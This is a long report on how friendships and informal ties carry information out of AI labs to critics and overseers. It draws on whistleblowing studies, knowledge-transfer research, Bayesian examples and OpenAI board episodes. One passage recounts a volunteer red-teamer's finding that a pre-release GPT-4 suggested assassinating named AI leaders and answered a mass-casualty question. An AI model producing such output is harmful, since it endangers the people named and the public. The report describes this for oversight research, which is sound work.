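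People who don't report a friend's misconduct may still confront the friend. *The Relational Nature of Punishment*, a January 2026 paper based on five experiments with 2,170 participants, found that people wanted less punishment from the authorities for someone close to them, but were more likely to confront that person and impose a punishment of their own. An engineer who discovers that a friend on her team has skipped a safety test might therefore tell him to run it. This could fix the problem faster than a report would, but nobody outside the team would learn that the test had been skipped, even if it kept happening.

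These results apply best to AI labs when a report would expose a particular friend. Many worries about AI instead concern a decision by senior management, such as releasing a model early, and reporting these may conflict with the insider's loyalty to a team or to the company's mission. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalty to a narrow group and loyalty to a wider one, and that reminders of the wider group may make it easier to speak up. An insider with close friends among the lab's critics might find it easier to think of herself as part of the wider AI safety community, and so be more willing to report, though nobody has tested this.

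The same friends could also affect how much an insider loses socially by speaking up. Beri and Baker worry that this loss will be large in AI because the industry is so tight-knit, although their main evidence is one former insider's description of life in San Francisco. One of Kesselheim's interviewees said that after she complained, nobody at work would speak to her. An AI insider shunned like this might still have welcoming friends outside, and some of them might admire her for speaking up. But if those friends are also close to her colleagues, she could lose both groups at once.

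People may underestimate how much concern for others and loyalty matter in whistleblowing. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a study by Dungan, Young and Waytz in which 150 people from many professions were poor at predicting how strongly these motives were connected to whistleblowing. They also expected organisational factors to matter much more than they did. If lab managers make the same mistake, they may rely too much on improving their reporting hotlines.

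### A friend outside the lab

The studies of loyalty concern an insider's closeness to the wrongdoer, not to a listener. Being close to a listener could make an insider more or less likely to speak up.

There is some direct evidence that a confidant can encourage a report. Only 6 of Kesselheim's 26 interviewees had set out to bring the kind of lawsuit they eventually brought. The others did so after consulting a lawyer about something else, or because family or friends encouraged them to sue. The researchers don't say how many were encouraged by family or friends. They also interviewed only people who had sued, so the study excludes anyone whose friends talked them out of it.

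Two other findings are suggestive. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite research on Norwegian public employees in which contact with a union made people more likely to take a concern beyond their line manager, though still within the organisation. A union representative is a trusted listener with some independence, but also has an official role and some power, which most friends lack. In a 2020 study that Matthew Warren summarised for the British Psychological Society, people became less inclined to protect a close friend when they thought about their dilemma in the third person. Talking to an outsider might provide similar distance, but the study's participants did the exercise alone.

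An insider who tells a friend may instead feel they have already done something, and so never make a report. This is plausible, especially if the friend is an AI safety researcher who seems better placed to act. But none of these studies measured whether people felt relieved after confiding in someone, or compared what people with and without a confidant did next. Relief could just as well help an insider keep going, since many whistleblowers suffer from stress.

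Stories of helpful friends can't show which effect is larger. Suppose that, of 100 worried insiders, 20 would report if they had nobody to confide in. If talking to a friend persuades one in ten of the other 80 to report, that adds eight reports. If it also leaves two in five of the original 20 feeling that they have done enough, that removes eight. The total is still 20, but an interviewer who met only the people who reported would hear eight of them credit a friend and would miss the eight who didn't report because they had talked to one.

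A better test would follow people from when they first became worried and record whom they told and whether they later made a report. People who confide in friends may differ from those who don't, and the test would still have to account for that. The evidence that people hesitate to report their friends is stronger than the evidence that an outside friend can help someone report. There is no evidence yet on whether confiding replaces reporting.

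### Confidential advice

An advice service can give an insider some of what a friend offers. Public Concern at Work, whose callers supplied the British data, gave free advice on how to raise a concern lawfully but did not investigate the concerns itself. Beri and Baker propose that a government whistleblower office for AI should include a similar advice body, partly because whistleblowers often seemed to them too distressed to make good decisions.

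In December 2024, OAISIS, since renamed AIWI, announced a service designed for AI lab staff (*Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). Insiders can use it to put anonymous questions to independent experts, who help them judge whether something is a cause for concern.

AIWI explains the process through an invented employee called Tom. His lab does not publish its safety test results, and he can't tell whether he is overreacting. He does not want to reveal what his lab does, so he uses his own computer and the anonymous browsing network Tor to ask, in general terms, whether a lab like his should publish these results. Once he is satisfied with the answers, he can stop or ask for an introduction to a support organisation where legal privilege protects what he shares. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity and promises never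 to act on a question without the insider's consent.

*Launching Third Opinion* states that the service is not a whistleblowing service. It doesn't accept confidential information, and insiders who use it have no duty to act on the answer. The service helps insiders judge a problem, but they still have to tell someone who can act on it. AIWI's *Contact Hub* offers some help with that step by supplying AI experts to established whistleblower organisations, whose lawyers may not understand the technical side of a case.

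An expert who doesn't know the insider has less reason than a friend to spare her feelings or protect her colleagues. But the ban on confidential details removes much of what makes some worries convincing. An expert can say whether labs normally publish a certain kind of test, but can't say much about whether a particular manager has stopped listening to bad news. A friend who has heard about that manager for two years might be able to. This kind of advice therefore suits specific warnings better than vague concerns about a lab's direction or culture. It also isn't meant to provide company through a case that lasts five years. One of Kesselheim's interviewees recommended a minister or a therapist for that, because both have to keep confidences.

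Psst.org, another support service, tries to spare employees from being the only person to complain. It lets them leave information in an encrypted safe and looks for others from the same organisation with matching concerns. Its co-founder told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that it had received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions to the safe from 55 employees. Not all the requests came from AI labs, and the figures don't include the number of matches. An outside critic with several friends at one lab could also notice that their concerns match, but he would have to reveal some of what one friend had told him before another could confirm it.

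## What private conversation carries well and badly

An insider can pass on some kinds of knowledge to a critic much better by talking as friends than by sharing documents, but other kinds lose their value as soon as somebody repeats them. Most of the research on this comes from physics laboratories, steel mills and the stock market, so applying it to AI labs takes some guesswork.

### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

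*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Collins interviewed scientists at all seven and at five laboratories in North America. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser early in 1970. Other groups had reached only about half an atmosphere, because the electric current that powers such a laser tends to collapse into a spark. The new device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

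He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, although several groups had tried and some had unpublished reports. One of the Canadians told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Many failed after their first visit and had to go back or call with more questions.

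The difficulty arose partly because the experts did not know which parts of their own knowledge mattered. One laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that its builders thought insignificant. A visitor noticed this only because he had built such lasers himself. Another group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up.

Personal ties had a lot to do with who learned from whom. Collins identified twelve transfers of knowledge that had helped a laboratory build its first laser. Six followed earlier exchanges of information on other subjects, and five involved people who knew each other directly or through someone else. In one case, a scientist had been best man to someone in another department of the laboratory that helped. Only one transfer started with a letter to strangers, and that relationship was fragile at first.

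Collins acknowledged that he had picked a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so few people had learned the necessary skills as students, and anyone could see whether a laser worked. But he thought all knowledge, even pure mathematics, depends partly on unwritten skills. He later said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about following formulae.

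### Engineers who help their rivals

The British laser groups competed with each other for grants and prestige, and most of them shared little. Steel companies have shared more. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, interviewed managers at eleven American companies that made steel from scrap. He chose the four largest, six others at random and one that people in the industry had called an exception. Managers at the first ten all said their staff routinely traded technical know-how with other companies, including direct competitors. Some had trained a rival's workers for free.

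An engineer with a problem calls someone he has met at a conference who works for another company. If the answer is vital to the second engineer's employer, he keeps it to himself. Otherwise he helps, and expects help in return some day.

Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece is worth R to a company that has it, plus an extra ΔR if the other company doesn't. If both share, each has know-how worth 2R. If neither shares, each has R + ΔR. Both therefore do better by sharing when R is greater than ΔR. If R is 10, for example, each company gets 20 when both share. When neither does, each gets 13 if exclusivity adds 3, or 25 if it adds 15. In either case, a company does best in the short run by taking its rival's know-how and offering nothing, so the trade depends on people expecting to deal with each other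 again.

The model fits what aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students. The engineers said they talked freely most of the time, stopped when their companies were about to compete for a big government contract, and started again afterwards. If AI lab staff behave similarly, they will be most guarded just before a major release, when critics would most like to hear from them. The comparison is loose because most critics don't compete with the lab. An insider who talks to one is more likely to worry about embarrassing her employer or losing her job.

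Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested these ideas by surveying 294 technical managers in the American steel industry. In the previous year, 83% of them had given information to someone at another steel company. Schrader asked half of the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused, then compared the 119 granted requests with the 85 refused ones. Managers were more likely to help if they expected that helping would make the other person more willing to help them later, and if the person asking was technically knowledgeable. They were less likely to help a direct competitor.

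Friendship made no detectable difference to whether a manager answered. Schrader suggested that it matters earlier, because people find it easier to ask a friend for help than to ask a stranger. A critic with friends at a lab may therefore learn more mainly because he asks more questions. Having something to offer in return, such as research results or a good understanding of the insider's technical problem, would also help him. But the managers were deciding whether to give technical advice, and friendship might matter much more when the answer could get someone sacked.

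### What a critic could pick up

Some important knowledge about AI also circulates mainly by word of mouth. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, partly because many of the field's ideas existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs" and shared offices. The interviews covered how AI might develop and what could go wrong, so they don't show how much staff tell outsiders about how their lab works.

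In an invented example, a lab states in a published report that its staff tested a new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks and found nothing alarming. Over several evenings, a friend on the testing team tells a critic that they had four days instead of the usual two weeks. The software kept crashing, so they ran half the tests on an earlier version of the model. The colleague who is best at drawing out models' abilities was busy with another project. All of this may be consistent with the lab's rules, and every sentence in the report may be true. But the critic now knows that the result is weaker evidence than it seemed, and he has some idea of what to ask about the next report.

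A close friend is probably better than an acquaintance at explaining something complex. Hansen (1999), in *The search-transfer problem*, studied 120 product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties to other divisions helped teams find useful knowledge but made it harder to transfer complex knowledge, which tended to require a strong tie. Teams with weak ties finished sooner if the knowledge was simple and later if it was highly complex.

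*Knowledge Networks*, which also analysed 120 projects at an electronics company, found that direct relationships between units helped with knowledge that nobody had written down. When the knowledge was already in writing, these relationships did more harm than good, because they took time to maintain and the teams needed them less.

This suggests that at AI labs, an acquaintance could tell a critic that the tests were short, or who ran them, while a friend could help him understand whether short tests are still useful. But Hansen's engineers all worked for the same company and could presumably explain things openly, whereas an insider at a lab may have to leave out details that a complex explanation needs.

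Unlike most critics, the laser builders could also visit the other laboratory and look at the machine. A critic usually hears about the tests in conversation and never watches anyone run one, so he will probably pick up less tacit knowledge than the laser builders did, unless he has done similar work himself.

### Stock analysts and their old universities

Some private information is worth money, which makes its effects easier to measure. In *Sell-Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) studied analysts at banks and brokers who advise investors on which shares to buy or sell. An analyst's recommendations on a company did better, by up to 6.60% a year, when the analyst had attended the same university as one of its senior officers. This is probably the cleanest evidence that personal ties carry information out of companies.

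*Sell Side School Ties*, a 2008 version of the study, calculates the returns of an imaginary investor who bought every share that a tied analyst recommended buying and bet against every share that an untied analyst recommended buying. The investor waited a day before acting, to exclude any immediate jump in price. Both groups of shares had buy recommendations, so the researchers attributed the difference in returns to the tie. The data covered 1,820 analysts and nearly 57,000 recommendations from 1993 to 2006. The gap appeared for ties formed both at Ivy League universities and elsewhere, so it wasn't just a sign that graduates of famous universities pick better shares.

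One plausible explanation was that company officers told fellow alumni things they didn't tell others. Another was that alumni knew which of their fellow graduates were good managers. Regulation FD, an American rule that took effect in October 2000, helped to separate the two. It required companies to give important information to all investors at once instead of telling favoured analysts first. This would make private tips riskier, but it wouldn't stop an analyst from knowing that an old classmate was competent.

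The premium fell sharply after the rule. The table shows two versions of the result from an appendix by Cohen and colleagues. The last column is the t-statistic, which is the size of the fall divided by its standard error. Researchers conventionally treat values above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Whom the analyst shared a university with | Premium before the rule, per year | Premium after the rule, per year | t-statistic for the fall |
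|---|---|---|---|
| A senior manager | 9.36% | About 3.1% | 1.73 |
| A senior manager or a director | 8.16% | About 1.7% | 2.38 |

The premium after the rule was too small to distinguish from zero, which is more accurate than calling it nearly zero, as the study does. The uncertainty is greatest in the first row, where even the fall could be due to chance. The second row uses more ties and gives a clearer result, and both rows show the premium falling. Lauren Cohen told IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2010) that the rule had "basically squashed the information being transferred" through these ties.

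The researchers also looked at Britain, which did not introduce a similar rule at that time. The premium there was even larger, at 24% a year according to IR Impact, and did not fall significantly after 2000. This makes it less likely that a worldwide change, such as the end of the technology boom, explains the American result. But the British data cover an average of only 26 analysts a year, and just one in 1994, so they could easily have missed a change. Britain had also prohibited selective disclosure since the 1980s, which suggests that having such a rule is not always enough to stop it. (Whether any rule of this kind reaches AI labs is a separate question, which comes later.)

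The same researchers had earlier found a similar premium for school ties among mutual fund managers, but Regulation FD made little difference to it. They suggested that the fund managers may have benefited from their ties in a different way, or that analysts changed their behaviour because regulators were investigating their conflicts of interest at the time. If the second explanation is right, the rule accounts for less of the change among analysts.

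The most important result for oversight is that ties gave analysts no advantage when they recommended selling. Company officers may have shared good news with fellow alumni and kept bad news to themselves, or the analysts may have heard the bad news too but not used it, to keep their access. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and either would be a problem for critics who rely on friends at a lab, because they mainly need to hear bad news.

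The study has other limits as a guide to AI labs. It treated an analyst and an officer as tied if they had attended the same university, which does not show that they were friends. The researchers did not know when 70% of the analysts had graduated, so many of the pairs may never have met as students. They also could not identify what the officers passed on. Tied analysts were no better than others at forecasting earnings, and much of their advantage took between two and eight months to show up in share prices.

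It was also the analysts' job to use what they heard. An analyst could turn a hint into a buy recommendation without naming the source, and would eventually learn from the share price whether it was right. Critics who accuse a lab of cutting corners will have to explain how they know, and may never find out whether they were correct.

### How much to believe a friend

Physicists could check what they had learned by switching on the laser, and steel engineers could try a rival's advice the same day. A critic usually has to decide how much to believe without such a test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is one way to think about that decision. The figures below are invented for illustration.

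Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a lab's new model has a serious safety problem. A friend at the lab then tells him that there is one. He thinks there is a 40% chance she would say this if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false, perhaps because she had misunderstood something. Her report is therefore four times as likely if the problem is real. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. He should take the report seriously, but there is still probably no serious problem.

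Vague reports are weaker evidence. "They rushed the safety tests" could mean that the team skipped some tests, or that everyone worked through the weekend to finish them all. Suppose staff complain like this about 80% of the models that have a serious problem and 60% of those that don't. The complaint is only 1.33 times as likely when there is a problem, so it should raise the critic's estimate of the chance of a problem from 10% to just 13%. Vagueness affects concerns more than warnings, because staff can have many reasons for feeling that a lab is becoming careless.

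A precise report can also mislead if the speaker leaves out context. One laser laboratory gave others the correct equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that they had to follow them exactly. A group that believed this found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed them roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that conversation between the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000. The source was honest but did not know how much precision the laser needed. Similarly, an insider might tell a critic that a skipped test was essential, unaware that another team had already covered the same danger in a different way.

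Some of the physicists left things out on purpose. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about everything important. One said that he had "always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An insider could do the same with a friend to protect a colleague or avoid an argument, and the friend would think the insider had been completely open.

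### Stories that pass through several people

Critics often hear stories secondhand. Collins found that nobody could pass on the skill of building the laser unless they had built a working one themselves. Scientists twice told him about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one. A lab employee from another department might likewise repeat accurately that a model failed a test, but be unable to say whether models often fail it or whether the failure matters.

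Simple facts survive retelling better than skills do, but people may still add or drop something. Suppose that each person who retells a story has a 10% chance of turning a harmless remark into an alarming one, and always passes on an alarm that was raised. In the example above, the friend had a 40% chance of raising the alarm if the problem was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. If one person passes on what she said, the critic has a 46% chance of hearing an alarm if the problem is real and a 19% chance if it isn't. Hearing an alarm should then raise his belief to 21% instead of 31%, or to only 17% after a second retelling.

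Steel managers had a good way of avoiding this. Several told Schrader in interviews that they should not pass on what they had learned from another company, though they could say that the information existed and whom to ask. This was meant mainly to protect the original company's interests, but it also let anyone who needed the details get them first-hand. An insider who has broken a confidentiality agreement will rarely want her friend to give out her name.

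### Three reports, or one report three times

Critics with many friends at a lab may hear the same story several times. The repetition can be very strong evidence or add almost nothing, depending on where the story came from.

If three insiders have each noticed a problem independently, the critic should multiply his odds by four for each report. This raises them from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%. But if one insider noticed it and told the other two, who would have repeated it whether or not it was true, their reports add nothing to hers.

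| What the critic has heard | How likely he should think the problem is |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| One report | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 88% |
| Three reports that trace to one source | 31% |

If a critic can't tell whether his three friends' reports are independent, an estimate halfway between the two cases, around 60%, is usually too high. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that the three would speak independently or that two of them would repeat whatever the third said. If the problem is real, three independent friends have only a 6.4% chance of all mentioning it (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), while one friend and two repeaters have a 40% chance of producing three reports. Hearing three reports therefore makes a single source more likely than he first thought. Once he accounts for this, the probability that the problem is real is only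 34%.

The answer depends on how readily the friends repeat things. If the chance that both would pass the story on were only one in four, the probability would be 41%. So the critic should be especially careful with stories that people enjoy repeating, since he can hear them from several people without anyone having confirmed them.

Insiders' reports are often partly independent. Three insiders may have attended the same meeting and each formed their own view of it. They could reliably confirm what a manager said, but if the manager had misread the test results, all three would be wrong about the results. Close friends are especially prone to such shared errors, because they hear the same things and discuss them with each other before any of them talks to the critic.

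### Checking without exposing the source

The simplest way to find out where a story came from is to ask each friend, "Did you see this yourself?" That exposes nobody, and an honest yes from all three would make the story much more convincing. But people aren't always sure how they learned something. Collins cites a physicist who complained that within six months of hearing an idea, many people forget who suggested it. An insider who first heard about a problem at lunch may later feel she has always known about it.

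If a critic's friend at a lab tells him something she heard from a colleague, he needs to know which colleague, and she may refuse to say. He can't easily ask his other friends there either, because the question would reveal that someone has been talking to him.

He could instead compare the details. Independent witnesses usually notice slightly different things, while people who repeat a story often repeat the same odd phrase or mistake. Unfortunately, insiders tend to leave out details that could identify them, which gives their friend less to compare. For example, an exact description of a meeting that only three people attended narrows the source down to three.

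Asking the lab can also expose the source. A specific question, such as whether the team ran its last tests on an earlier version of the model, could let managers work out roughly who had spoken. A general question about whether testing was thorough protects the source, but the lab can answer it with a general reassurance. An official investigator could request the test records of several projects at once to hide which one prompted the request, but a friend usually has no power to do that.

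An intermediary can solve part of the problem. Psst.org, a service that looks for matching concerns from the same organisation, could ask each person whether they had first-hand knowledge without telling them about the others. This approach would still depend on more than one person coming forward and remembering correctly.

Otherwise the critic may have to test the story against public evidence. If a friend tells him that the lab skipped a particular test, he can see whether the published safety report mentions that test. An omission would support her story, though labs leave things out of reports for other reasons too. The check also takes time, and the lab may release the model before the report appears.

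## Cases in which word reached overseers or outsiders privately

Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left its board in 2018, later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly betraying its charitable mission. Former directors and executives had to answer questions under oath, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. The court ruled against Musk, KQED reported, but the case did not depend on whether OpenAI's board had been right to fire Altman in 2023. Other labs may have had similar episodes that no lawsuit has revealed.

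OpenAI's directors were insiders with legal power over the company, so cases in which someone told a director something privately are only partial evidence of what outside critics can learn from friends at AI labs. The table rates how closely each case fits that question.

| Case | Who told whom | Fit with the question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tester, 2022 | A tester told friends in AI safety, then a director | Close, though the tester was not an employee | OpenAI dropped the tester |
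| Test in India, 2022 | Someone told a director in a hallway | Partial: an overseer heard, and nothing shows a friendship | The board's distrust of Altman grew |
| Startup Fund, 2023 | A director overheard talk at a dinner party | Weak: nobody meant to pass anything on | Directors questioned executives |
| Sutskever's concerns, 2023 | The chief scientist told a director he seldom saw | Partial: an overseer heard, through a weak tie | The board fired Altman, who returned four days later |
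| Zilis and Musk, from 2018 | An adviser kept a former director informed | Close in form, but the listener became a rival | No known gain in safety |
| Theranos, 2014–15 | A former laboratory director told outside sceptics, then a reporter | Fairly close, in another industry | Press exposure |

### A tester who asked his friends

In August 2022, OpenAI gave some customers early access to the model it later released as GPT-4. One was Nathan Labenz, whose company made video production software. He spent two months as an unpaid member of the red team, a group of about 30 outsiders who looked for dangerous behaviour in the model. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls that the model tried to satisfy any request, however vile. When he posed as an opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. A later version that was supposed to refuse unsafe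 requests still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 but that its successor might be too dangerous without better controls. He asked whether the company had set any conditions for the release. Staff thanked him for the feedback and said they could not discuss it. He had reported through the formal channel but could not know whether anyone senior would read his report.

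He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4, but no credible summary of what it could do. They advised him to talk to OpenAI's board, and he reached a director. She had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it, although he had received access as a customer more than two months earlier.

Labenz had also consulted another member of the red team, who told OpenAI about the conversation. The company removed Labenz from the team for talking to people outside. When the director asked about the matter, OpenAI staff told her he was not to be trusted, and she wrote to him that she would handle it internally from then on. He considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better controls, which reassured him.

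Labenz was a volunteer tester, not a staff member, but his is the closest known case to the kind this report examines. His friends outside the lab helped him make a report, rather than substituting for one, by telling him who had the power to act and would probably listen. But they couldn't vouch for him once OpenAI had questioned his reliability. The director had to choose between believing a stranger and believing the company she oversaw, and she might have found a friend harder to dismiss.

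The account comes from Labenz himself, who published it in the days after Altman's dismissal, when any story about the board would attract readers. He doubted that he had caused the dismissal. His account also doesn't show whether the director later asked harder questions about safety, which would have been the most useful result.

### A hallway and a dinner party

The next two episodes come from the journalist Keach Hagey, who interviewed dozens of people for her book *The Optimist* (2025) and published an excerpt in The Wall Street Journal. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises the excerpt.

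OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, who also worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not mention this at a six-hour board meeting, and a director learned about it afterwards in a hallway conversation.

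Toner confirmed part of this under oath. In video testimony reported by Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, she said she had learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. She added that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". Only Hagey's account mentions the hallway. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the test in India as one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman.

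Anyone could have seen traces of the test online. Fortune (2023) reports that on 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum that a chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". A critic who saw the post would have known that Microsoft was testing a peculiar chatbot, but not that it ran on GPT-4 or that a safety review had been skipped. Someone who knew about the review could have told him in one sentence how to interpret the complaint.

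The other episode concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which the company had announced in 2021 to invest in young businesses. In summer 2023, a director overheard people talking about it at a dinner party. The directors then discovered that Altman personally owned the fund. OpenAI executives first explained this as a temporary arrangement for tax reasons, and later said it had been quicker to set up that way. Altman received no fees and no share of the profits, so his ownership may have been a legal formality. But Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board about it. Meyer (2024) noted in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* that Altman had given up control of the fund by then.

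Neither episode clearly involved a personal tie. The hallway conversation may have been with an employee who happened to meet a director at the office, and the guests at the dinner party were not trying to warn anyone. The two cases do show that an overseer may need to hear very little. "Did you know about India?" or "Who owns the fund?" would have given a director enough to act on, because directors can demand documents and question executives. An outside critic who heard the same remark could ask OpenAI about it, but the company would not have to answer.

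OpenAI has disputed the significance of these complaints. After Toner's interview, it said it was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. It also pointed to an independent review, which had concluded that the board did not base its decision on concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. That conclusion is compatible with Toner's main complaint, which was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them. Altman rejects that complaint. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

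### The chief scientist and a director he seldom saw

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, also sat on its board. Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. Sutskever gave his own account under oath in October 2025, recorded in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left for unrelated reasons, which made a majority against Altman possible. Friendship had therefore affected oversight before anyone shared concerns privately, because Sutskever kept his from directors he thought would side with Altman.

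Sutskever and Toner were not close. Asked how often they had dealt with each other in 2023 before that conversation, he replied "Not too frequently", and he gave much the same answer about another independent director, Tasha McCauley. He presumably chose Toner over a close friend because she had a vote on the board. The British advice-line callers also mostly took their concerns to people with authority. His choice is poor evidence that an employee would tell a casual acquaintance who had no power over the lab.

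The private talks soon became more formal. One or more of the three independent directors, probably Adam D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about them.

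Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had also complained to board members privately. By Hagey's account, Murati had previously raised problems directly with Altman. He responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she made clear that she did not plan to share her feedback with the board.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how he had checked the memo. He mostly hadn't, and he had not spoken to the company lawyer, the head of human resources or several others whose experiences he described. Another executive had made a claim to Murati about why Altman had left an earlier job. Murati repeated it to Sutskever, who passed it on to the directors. He had believed her, and said that checking it "didn't occur to me". In the memo he suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did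 not know whether they had done so. He now considers second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever's memo alleged, in a claim that went unchecked, that Altman had misrepresented the company lawyer's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before the safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati supported this claim in 2026 when she testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip that review. Her testimony is much better evidence than the memo because she had been part of the conversation, but it does not prove that Altman knew he was wrong. The directors could have asked the lawyer in 2023, and his answer would have helped them whether it supported or contradicted the memo.

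### Why better information did not give the board control

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board fired Altman as chief executive on a video call. By the following Tuesday he had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were leaving the board.

The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues from Hagey's reporting that they stayed quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. They made her interim chief executive and counted on her support but did not tell even her why they had fired Altman. She soon joined those who wanted him back.

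Critics with a friend inside a lab face the same problem, but the directors, unlike most critics, could have questioned the lawyer and the head of human resources themselves. They might then have gathered enough evidence to explain the decision without relying on anything Murati had given them. That would have taken time, and Altman might have found out. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

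Altman also had personal ties, and they worked faster. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). An employee who got such a call from a trusted boss could compare it with a short public statement from directors few staff are likely to have known. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

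Loyalty was only part of the reason staff supported Altman. Nearly 800 employees stood to profit from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Many threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the staff and Microsoft could leave it in charge of an almost empty company. Sutskever testified that he was trying to save OpenAI from destruction when he signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

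Mowshowitz thinks the board could have won if it had explained itself. He is a strong critic of Altman, and a clearer statement would not have removed the employees' financial interest or Microsoft's offer. Still, it might have kept Murati on the board's side, and without her the directors had no obvious successor the staff would accept.

Personal connections also gave OpenAI's lawyers a way to question the directors' motives. At the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Eddy then asked about a proposal, made the weekend after Altman's dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever remembered the proposal but did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, and the talks ended almost at once.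 The connections do not show that Toner acted for Anthropic, but the questioning shows how easily an opponent can use an overseer's ties to cast doubt on her reasons, even when her information is good.

The episode probably left the public better informed. Several of the directors' complaints are now in sworn testimony, and OpenAI commissioned an outside review that might not have happened otherwise. But the people who had learned the most about Altman's conduct lost their power to oversee him.

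### Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk

Shivon Zilis became an unpaid adviser to OpenAI in 2016 and met Elon Musk there. She later worked for three of his companies. After he left OpenAI's board in 2018, she texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or begin to distance herself. Musk told her to stay close and said he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI staff to Tesla, according to Gold in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*.

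Zilis joined OpenAI's board in 2020, at Altman's invitation. She had twins with Musk in 2021 through IVF, and a confidentiality agreement kept his paternity secret. She told Altman and Brockman about it in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to publish the story. The board let her stay. Brockman testified that she had described the relationship as platonic. She resigned in 2023 as Musk's plans for a competing AI company became known.

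Zilis and OpenAI describe this arrangement differently. She testified that she did not discuss her board work with Musk. When a lawyer asked whether passing him information had been part of her job as a director, she answered "Certainly not", California Insider reported. Asked about divided loyalties, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome of AI for humanity. OpenAI alleged that, while still a director, she knew about Musk's plan to compete before the public did.

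Her voting record gives her some support. In 2023 she voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk fiercely criticised and later made central to his lawsuit. A director who simply followed his wishes would be unlikely to do that. But the vote doesn't show what they said to each other at home, and the 2018 message clearly shows what she intended then, two years before she became a director.

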